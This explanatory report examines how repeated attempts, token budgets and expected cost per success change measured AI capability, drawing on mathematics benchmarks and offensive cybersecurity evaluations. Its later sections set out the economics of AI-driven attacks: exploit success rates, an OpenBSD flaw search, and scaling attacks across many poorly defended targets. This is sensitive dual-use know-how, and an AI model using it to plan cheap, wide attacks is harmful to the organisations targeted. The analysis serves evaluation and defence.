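False acceptances can also hide a tenfold jump. If the true rates are 0.1% and 1% and the verifier accepts 1% of failures, the measured rates will be about 1.1% and 2%, so the new model will seem less than twice as good. In practice the problem may be worse, because weaker models seem to produce more false successes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran much more thorough tests on programs that had passed the standard unit tests of two coding benchmarks. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the standard tests would have been wrong.

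They also calculated how many attempts a user should make if a faulty program does harm. The best number was often below ten, even when attempts cost nothing. The problems that a model hasn't solved after many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. Rejecting a correct program does less damage because the user can usually keep trying.

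### When attempts are not independent

The pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with probability p. Suppose a faulty harness makes success impossible in half the test sessions, and p is 2% in the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in a session of 100 attempts falls from 63% to 43%. Shared conditions make pass@k lower, and pass^k higher, than they would be for independent attempts with the same average success rate.

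As a rough correction, *UpSkill* (2026) suggests replacing k with k / (1 + (k−1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between attempts. If ρ is 0.1, any number of attempts counts as at most ten independent ones. Bay and Yearick derive the same expression but show that it is exact only for calculating how precisely repeated attempts measure an average success rate. Pass@k depends on the whole distribution of success rates, so the correction can be badly off.

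They also distinguish differences in difficulty between tasks from dependence between attempts at a single task. Differences in difficulty make attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, but calculating pass@k task by task already allows for this. Dependence between attempts at a single task would make the formula inaccurate, but it was close to zero in the published records they analysed. I expect it to be larger when attempts share a harness, a computer or notes from earlier attempts.

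In the Firefox test, almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, so fixing both would have prevented nearly all of them.

### Does training widen a model's reach?

Developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. This reliably raises pass@1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether the training also lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

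They compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters, before and after such training, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero.

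With hundreds of attempts, the original models may have guessed some of the answers, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model on 23. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much harder. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve.

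*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes how general this result is. It tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it initially could not solve in 256 attempts, but overtraining made it lose the ability to solve others, so the total can fall despite real gains. Training only on the problems the model solved least often raised its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the original model's.

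*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can become able to solve new problems just by getting better at steps it already knows. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it will succeed about once in 1,250 attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about once in eight. For most users this is a new ability, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

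Liu (2026) argues the other side with a mathematical proof in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. Liu assumes that a model divides its attempts among a fixed set of strategies and that training can only change how often it uses each one. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any rise in pass@1 must make the model less likely to solve at least one problem.

Suppose strategy A solves 90 of 100 problems and strategy B solves the other 10. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@100 of almost exactly 100%. If training makes it use A 99.9% of the time, pass@1 rises to 90%, but pass@100 falls to 91%, because the model now almost never tries B.

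The proof holds only under certain assumptions. Liu shows that the trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, and that the original model need not overtake the trained one if the losses do not fall on the hardest problems. More importantly, the analysis does not allow for training to improve a strategy or create a new one, which is what the other side says happens. The claim that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore seems too strong.

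How developers weight the training problems also affects pass@k. Decugis and colleagues note that under a common training method, a model learns fastest from problems it solves about half the time and learns nothing from those it never solves. Giving more weight to problems with success rates of 25–40% produced the best pass@100. Their own method, which adjusts the weights during training, beat the best fixed weightings at every k they report on a programming benchmark. Because this comparison is mainly with other training methods, it doesn't prove that their method extends what the original model could do, but it suggests that developers can avoid some of the loss.

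A higher single-attempt rate can thus come with a wider, equal or even narrower reach. Each model had one attempt per flaw in ExploitGym, so the result doesn't show how many of Mythos Preview's 157 successes Opus 4.6 could have matched in a hundred attempts. Running Opus 4.6 many more times on the flaws that only Mythos Preview exploited would help to answer this. Even if Opus 4.6 eventually succeeded on most of them, an attacker would still benefit from needing one attempt instead of a hundred.

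## Repeated attempts in mathematics evaluations

Mathematics is a good subject for publicly testing how much repeated attempts add. Solving a hard problem harms nobody, so evaluators can publish which problems a model solved and how often. Exact answers and formal proofs are also easy to check. Epoch AI has run such tests with FrontierMath, whose Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and whose Tier 4 covers research-level mathematics.

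### Thirty-two attempts at each problem

In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 made 32 attempts at each of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model that solves a problem in only one of 32 attempts probably didn't guess the answer.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Share | Gain from doubling |
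|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

GPT-5's gains shrank by about a point with each doubling of attempts. Earlier research had suggested that the gains would stay about the same, in which case GPT-5 would eventually solve nearly everything. Epoch AI extrapolated that the next doubling would add roughly half a point and later ones nothing, and guessed that the score would level off below 50%. The failures also didn't follow a power law, since the first doubling removed 8% of the unsolved problems and the last only 2.5%, as you would expect if some problems were impossible for GPT-5.

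As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 could solve a large share of the unsolved problems with 100 more attempts, but it could still solve a small share. If a tenth of the unsolved problems had been solvable this way, a random sample of ten would have missed all of them about 35% of the time. Some of the ten might also be solvable at a very low rate. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would fail all 132 attempts about 88% of the time.

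Running other models added fewer solved problems than one might expect. Together, 127 runs of many models from several developers solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that the other runs did not. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only one of these models that could search the web.

Epoch AI estimated a ceiling of 70% for all these models by starting with the 57% and adding the gains it expected from further runs. It added about seven percentage points for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent together and another six for everything else. It assumed that another 10% of the problems were faulty, which left about 20% that were sound but that the models of the time could not solve.

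### Many of the problems were faulty

The allowance for faulty problems was much too small. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark. The corrected version came out in June. It fixed 123 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and dropped five more, 43% in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

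In October 2025, the share of private problems that no model had ever solved was also 43%. The totals don't show how far the two groups overlap, and some errors did not stop models from getting credit. But if the overlap was large, models had already solved most of the sound problems at least once, and the curve levelled off mainly because of the benchmark. GPT-5's plateau would then be weak evidence of what it could do. Anthropic's advice to suspect the task when a model fails 100 times in a row would have helped here.

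Scores on the new version are much higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5 first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Three months earlier, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a then-record 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old Tiers 1–3. Part of the rise from 50% to 87% comes from the corrections, since Epoch AI found that they raised scores across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. In the extreme case where no model could get credit for a faulty problem, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% of all problems would already have been about 87% of the sound ones.

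Fable 5's score does not refute the 70% ceiling, which applied to older models on the uncorrected problems, but the ceiling would have been badly misleading as a forecast. A more useful prediction from the 2025 study was that later models would reliably solve the problems that some model had already solved at least once, and the Tier 4 results support this.

### Extra attempts on the hardest problems

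Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a January 2026 run of GPT-5.2 Pro. Earlier models had together solved 13 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 in a single run, but only 4 of the 35 that no model had solved. Even one earlier success was therefore a good sign that the next model would solve the problem. Part of the difference must come from faulty problems among the 35, since the June revision corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems.

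Two evaluations gave the same model both single and repeated runs:

| Model | One run | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 17% (two runs) |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 38% (ten runs) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | – |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of its two runs but eight across both, so each run solved two problems that the other missed. With ten attempts, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 matched the score that the more expensive Pro version reached with one. The single-run figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and the ten-run figure from Epoch AI.

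In one of the extra runs, GPT-5.4 solved a problem that no model had solved before. The problem's author, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, examined all eleven of GPT-5.4's attempts in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, with help from an AI coding tool. He divided the official solution into seven steps. The ten failed attempts earned an average of 2.2 points out of 7. GPT-5.4 fully found the last step, a symmetry that simplifies the whole calculation, only in the successful eleventh attempt.

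Without the answer key, a user would have struggled to identify the correct attempt. GPT-5.4 called its correct answer "our best guess" and expressed about as much doubt as in the failed attempts. A vote would not have chosen the correct answer either, because it appeared only once, while two failed attempts gave zero.

A model can also reach a correct final answer through a shortcut that the answer alone doesn't show. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently solved another new problem by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The preprint let it skip much of the intended work. Finding the preprint was useful research, but the author had meant to test a different ability.

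In a post reproduced in Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, Naskręcki wrote that such "early birds" point to a radical change in quality in the next models. His prediction was about right. By March 2026, models had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in at least one run. In June, Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version, solving 36 of its 41 private problems. Epoch AI had corrected at most 12 of those 36, so at least 24 were unchanged. Since models had solved only 20 problems by March, Fable 5 must have solved at least four unchanged problems that no model had solved by then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported 97.6% for its new model, or 40 of 41, though OpenAI took the best score from several effort settings. Tier 4 was nearly saturated half a year after GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem once in eleven attempts.

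### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

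OpenAI (2026) says that the proof came out of a test on a collection of Erdős problems. After verifying the proof, the company measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. The first proof showed only that the success rate was above zero, so making fresh attempts was a sensible way to check whether it was a fluke.

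OpenAI published the success rates only as a chart. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) compares the curve with the expected gain from making more attempts of the same length, and concludes that longer reasoning helps more. Making twice as many independent attempts can at most double the chance of a success. If Rybin is right, letting the model reason for twice as long at least roughly doubles its success rate where successes are rare. An evaluator who cuts attempts short and makes more of them would therefore underestimate the model.

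OpenAI chose the unit distance problem for the follow-up measurement because a model had already solved it, so even an exact success rate there can't be used to estimate the rate on the rest of the collection. Rybin estimates from the 120-page summary OpenAI released that the reasoning behind the proof cost under $100. That figure covers only the successful attempt, so if one attempt in a hundred succeeded, finding the proof would have cost up to $10,000.

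Rybin also estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. This could mean that the model reliably solves 0.4% of the problems and never solves the rest, or that it has a 0.4% chance of solving each one. More attempts would help only in the second case. Rybin suspects that the first case is closer to the truth but says that more experiments are needed to settle the question.

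### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* is one such experiment. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without internet access or human help. The proof checker compiled each submission in isolation, confirmed that it proved exactly the stated conjecture with no extra assumptions, and replayed the whole proof. These checks make a false success very unlikely and require no referees. The second round of First Proof, which uses ordinary written proofs, needed thirty experts to review 39 submissions. Grading hundreds of attempts per problem that way would be impractical.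 However, a model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it in Lean, so the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, for a score of 3%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1) settled none.

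Astra nearly had a third success. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the harness used an older model's rates, which were about half as high, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. Astra also disproved problem #1 in this run, but Epoch AI did not count it because its true cost, $405, exceeded the limit. With a $600 limit, Astra would have had at least three successes, or 4%.

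Epoch AI then ran Astra many more times, with larger budgets and different settings. It settled five conjectures in all.

| Problem | What it asks | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | How closely packed whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| #74 | Whether a graph that is nearly two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
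| #126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| #548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Which growth rates are possible when a graph must avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, between two and five at each, all of which failed. This fits Rybin's first reading better than the second. If every conjecture had the same chance of success, about 7% per attempt (roughly Astra's average over all these attempts), six successes out of six on one problem would be almost impossible. Astra could solve #74 and #126 dependably, could solve three more some of the time, and had little or no success with the rest. But two to five attempts are too few to distinguish a conjecture that Astra would never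 settle from one that it would settle once in fifty attempts. Astra settled two conjectures once in three attempts each, which suggests that others may have success rates too low to show up in so few attempts.

### Why two solutions matter more than 3%

The 3% success rate measures the share of the hardest Erdős problems that AI can settle for $300 each, but it is a poor guide to what the successes are worth. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi had suspected that the strange graphs in problem #74 exist, and Astra proved that they don't if the graph is close enough to being two-colourable. Mathematicians can use that theorem regardless of Astra's failures on the other 66 conjectures. The failures cost money, but the proof checker rejects them automatically, so they take up nobody's time. *FrontierMath Erdős* estimates the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000 and suggests that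 this is modest for an important open problem.

The average also hides how large the improvement was on particular problems. The four other models failed on #74 and #126, while Astra solved both on every attempt. Going from never solving these two problems to always solving them would add only about three points to the average over 68 problems. One failed attempt per model is weak evidence that the earlier models could never have solved them, and running those models repeatedly on these two problems would test this with little compute.

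Similar percentages can also represent very different achievements. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalized in Lean, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. The volunteers had not chosen the statements for importance, and some were variants or fragments of problems. Astra's 3% came from a list that Bloom had restricted to the most interesting and difficult problems.

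### The missing denominator

Before this benchmark, most evidence about AI and open problems came from announcements. The mathematician Terence Tao objected in a 2026 lecture, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős*, that "successes are announced and failures are not." A company that announces five solved problems might have tried 20 or 20,000, so its success rate could be 25% or 0.025%. Tao also complained that developers often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, that the extent of human guidance is unclear, and that parts of a solution may already have been in the literature. Bloom and his co-author, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, added that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

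GPT-5.4 Pro solved nothing when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate set of unsolved problems. Two outside users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, later got the same model to solve one of them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could solve that problem "at least some of the time" in Epoch AI's harness. That phrase could describe a model that succeeds nine times in ten or one that succeeds once in fifty.

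A fixed list and a fixed budget address most of Tao's complaints. Bloom chose the conjectures before the models tried them, and the results cover all 68, including the failures. Every model worked alone under the same published limits. None of the conjectures had a known proof that a model could copy. Models trained later may have seen proofs of those since solved, so evaluators will have to exclude those conjectures when comparing these models. Epoch AI also kept the extra attempts out of the 3% and reported their cost. Astra's attempts used more than $220,000 of computation in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. An announcement that Astra had settled five famous conjectures would have been true, but it would have omitted the 63 unsolved conjectures and most of the computing cost.

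The 3% figure applies only to these 68 conjectures under these limits, not to open problems in general. Bloom calls the selection personal and subjective, and seven of the problems concern the same kind of set, so a single new idea might settle several at once.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked at five well-known lists of open problems, including the mathematician Ben Green's 100, and counted three problems solved with AI in 2026. Such lists make it hard to ignore the unsolved problems, but they don't record how many times people tried to solve them. A rise in solutions could therefore come from better models or from people running them far more often. METR raises the same possibility for software vulnerabilities. Reports of new ones rose sharply in 2026, perhaps partly because people spent much more money looking for them.

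## Attempt budgets and the cost of one success

A model can produce more successes if each attempt runs longer or if it makes more attempts. A longer attempt gives the model room to explore, notice mistakes and continue, while a new attempt discards the earlier work, including any mistakes. Evaluators limit both with an attempt budget, set in tokens, time, money or turns (a turn is one command from the model and the response to it).

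### Longer attempts or more of them

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared giving a model's whole token budget to one attempt with splitting the same budget equally among ten. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The results are averages over six models, at the largest budget tested on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts pull ahead |
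|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

At the largest budget, ten attempts beat one long attempt on every benchmark, but on the last three they did so only when each attempt had about half a million tokens or more. With less than that, one long attempt was better. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one, although that comparison used only twelve problems.

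The comparison probably makes the shorter attempts look better than they are. The harness ended an attempt when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and most unsuccessful attempts ended this way, before the model had used all its tokens. Splitting the budget therefore let the models use tokens that a single attempt would have left unused.

### How a cap lowers the measured rate

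Suppose a model would solve a task in 6% of attempts if nobody stopped it, and half of those successes take more than ten million tokens. An evaluator who stops every attempt at ten million tokens will measure 3%. If all the successes take more than that, the evaluator will measure 0%, however many attempts the model makes.

The effect of a cap also depends on whether it limits tool calls, time or spending. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, DeepSeek v4 Flash used an average of 145 tool calls per attempt and GPT-5.5 used 21, so a limit of 100 calls would have hurt DeepSeek far more. A time limit puts a model on slow servers at a disadvantage, and the effect of a spending limit depends on the price list, as GPT-6 Astra's uncounted $405 disproof showed. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted DeepSeek's success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%, while GPT-5.5 had already solved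 most of its challenges for less than $0.80.

A larger token budget doesn't always help a model that keeps running out. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. Models can also stop too soon. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test outside cybersecurity with a budget of five million tokens, 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent used about 1% of its budget and submitted 49 answers to a task that required millions. Some agents that did run out of tokens improved substantially when the researchers let them continue.

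### The scaling study by AISI and Irregular

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, published a joint study of much larger budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Because a model can process only so much text at once, AISI's harness condensed the earlier work as an attempt went on.

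In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

To show what this could mean for safety decisions, AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If success grows logarithmically with the budget, 25 times as many tokens adds 25 percentage points, so the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. The logarithmic rule is a poor guide to very low success rates, because it predicts zero success at about one million tokens, where a real model might still succeed once in a thousand attempts.

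Even at the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Repetition makes such evaluations expensive. At $10 per attempt, running each of 70 tasks a hundred times would cost $70,000.

AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the true rates precisely. This matters for the 8% because, with more attempts, the model might occasionally use only five million tokens to solve a task it first solved at 30 million. AISI also couldn't say precisely how much of the gain came from the models rather than the harness, and the study covered only cybersecurity.

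McFadyen and colleagues, who also work at AISI, later tested five benchmarks in other fields. They raised the limits well above those in typical published evaluations and let models submit more than one answer.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
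| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two programming benchmarks had little to gain, partly because their usual limits were already generous. HealthBench scores barely changed with a budget more than 600 times as large, so a larger budget doesn't always help much. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the harness gave models feedback on whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when it didn't. Someone testing an exploit on a private copy of a program gets that kind of feedback automatically.

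Token caps matter most for long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. A minute of human work takes thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions. On its narrow cyber tasks, the institute estimated that the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours long with 50 million. The trend in this length over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A tight cap can therefore hide a jump between two models, because neither has enough tokens to finish the tasks on which they differ.

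### Expected cost per success

Raising a budget increases both the success rate and the bill. In December 2025 Irregular proposed reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so:

expected cost per success = C / p

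*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) had already defined the same measure for individual problems and compared it with the cost of hiring a human expert. This comparison helps show whether the model makes a task cheaper than before.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from a leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
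|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeded more than twice as often on the network challenge as on the cryptographic one, but each success cost over four times as much. Nearly all of the $965 went to failed attempts. Successful attempts stop when they reach the goal, while failed ones often run to the turn limit, which was 1,000 for the network challenge and 100 for the cryptographic one.

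The expected cost of one success is an average, so an unlucky attacker would spend more. On the cryptographic challenge, $224 would buy 58 attempts and a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance would take 175 attempts and cost $667. Irregular argues that a challenge with a manageable cost per success "should be treated as practically solved", which seems right for anyone who can keep trying.

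For rare successes, the expected cost per success is more informative than an average score. If attempts cost $4 each, a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1% cuts the expected cost from $4,000 to $400. The measure also accounts for price, so if the new model costs ten times as much per attempt, the expected cost stays at $4,000. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Irregular reports that the average success rate on its multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 9% with GPT-5.4 to 26%, a factor of about 2.9, while the cost per success fell by a similar factor of 2.7.

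Averaging over tasks can still hide a rare success. Suppose each attempt costs $4, and a model solves an easy task half the time and a severe one once in a thousand attempts. If it makes equally many attempts at each, the combined cost per success is about $16, because almost all the successes come from the easy task. The severe task costs $4,000 per success. If the model becomes ten times better at the severe task, that task's cost per success falls to $400, but the combined figure falls by less than 2%. Evaluations therefore need to report the cost per success for each task, or at least for each level of severity.

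Refusals also distort the cost per solved challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, at $0.42, because it refused most attempts and a refusal costs almost nothing.

### Finding the cheapest budget

The expected cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops each attempt. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task, each limited to 50 million tokens at $0.20 per million. Sixty attempts succeed, and the evaluator records how many tokens each success took. The table shows what lower limits would have produced. For simplicity, the costs assume that every attempt uses its full limit, although successful ones would stop earlier.

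| Limit (tokens) | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $400 | $400 | – |
| 5 million | 10 | $1,000 | $100 | $67 |
| 10 million | 30 | $2,000 | $67 | $50 |
| 20 million | 50 | $4,000 | $80 | $100 |
| 50 million | 60 | $10,000 | $167 | $600 |

As the token limit on each attempt increases, the cost per success first falls and then rises. If the limit is very low, almost every attempt ends before it can succeed, and if it is very high, the evaluator keeps paying for attempts that stopped making progress long ago. Raising the limit lowers the cost per success as long as each additional success costs less than the current average, and raises it after that. Here the cost per success is lowest at a limit of ten million tokens.

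In general, if T is the number of tokens an attempt would need to succeed, b is the limit and c is the price per token:

cost per success = c × (average of the smaller of T and b) / (probability that T is at most b)

An attempt that would never succeed has an infinite T and so always uses the full limit. Meir and colleagues use a ratio of the same form to calculate how long to keep trying one problem before moving to another. AISI and Irregular both found U-shaped curves on their difficult challenges.

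An evaluator can compare limits using one set of attempts run with a high limit, by checking which successes would also have come within a lower one. This works only if the model wasn't told the limit, since a model may work differently when told it has few tokens left. When there are few successes, the lowest cost per success can also be partly luck. In Irregular's network challenge, a $10 limit would have cut the cost per success from $965 to at most $240 if every success had come in under $10, but the next success might take $30. For a fairer estimate, the evaluator could choose the limit using one batch of attempts and measure the cost with another.

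AISI suggests that testing at the minimum gives the most information about capability without overspending. That is reasonable for estimating how cheaply an attacker could operate, but it can understate what the model can do. In the example above, the cheapest limit would halve the measured success rate and miss every task that takes more than ten million tokens, like the 8% in AISI's study.

### The search that found the OpenBSD flaw

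Carlini and colleagues had Claude Mythos Preview search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total, and one of them found a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. That run cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Quoting only the $50 would understate the cost of the search by a factor of about 400.

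The $20,000 is only a rough estimate of the cost of finding another such flaw, because it rests on a single success. The runs were not repeated attempts at the same task, since Anthropic asks each agent to focus on a different file. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost would be about $500 per finding, but the OpenBSD flaw was the most critical of them, so that average doesn't estimate the cost of finding another flaw as serious. A similar search of the video software FFmpeg found several important flaws in several hundred runs, at a cost of roughly $10,000.

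### When a low success rate is enough

A low success rate is enough for an attacker who has many targets, can retry freely and loses little by failing. At a 0.1% success rate and $4 per attempt, an attacker who tried 10,000 targets once each would spend $40,000 and break into about ten. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that skilled attackers are too few to bother with them. A company with 50 employees may be safe today only because experts have more valuable targets. Cheap attempts would remove that protection, and defenders would have to investigate alerts even from attempts that failed.

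An attacker who needs to break into one live system may get only a single chance, because a failure can alert the defenders. If each failure has a probability d of ending the attack for good, the attacker's overall chance of success is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Overall chance if p = 1% | Overall chance if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |
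| 10% | 9% | 53% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% |

If an attacker can retry without limit, a tenfold rise in the success rate means they need a tenth as many attempts on average, but it doesn't change whether a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If the first failure ends the attack, the same rise makes success ten times as likely, though still unlikely, and the cost of an attempt hardly matters. The formula assumes that p stays constant, so it overstates the attacker's prospects if the target becomes harder after each failure.

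Recent models have improved more on attacks that tolerate failure than on avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate on multi-stage scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, but the rate on tasks that require evading security tools rose only from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra also did not succeed against fully hardened targets. These results suggest the risk has grown faster for poorly defended organisations than for well-defended ones.

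### Falling prices and different attackers

A cost per success can go out of date quickly. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of solving complex quantitative problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Irregular describes a hypothetical challenge that costs $500 today and might cost $50 in a year. It recommends repeating evaluations regularly or reporting token counts alongside dollars, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

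The cost per success doesn't fall with every new model. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more capable than GPT-5.5 but cost about the same or slightly more per success. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were much cheaper than Sol's, assuming the same price per token, but this comparison leaves out failed runs, so it doesn't give the change in cost per success.

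Attackers also differ in what they pay. A skilled group can invest in better tools and spend less on each attempt, while a novice who can't reproduce the evaluator's harness may need many more attempts. The tools are a fixed cost, so they add little to the cost of each success if the group attacks a thousand targets but a lot if it attacks one. Published figures often omit other costs. Kassianik and colleagues, for example, counted the models' tokens and paid tools but not servers or human analysts' time. Irregular suggests adding a margin to allow for attackers with lower costs than the evaluator's, which would matter especially if regulators based a threshold on cost.

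### Reporting a task that no attempt solved

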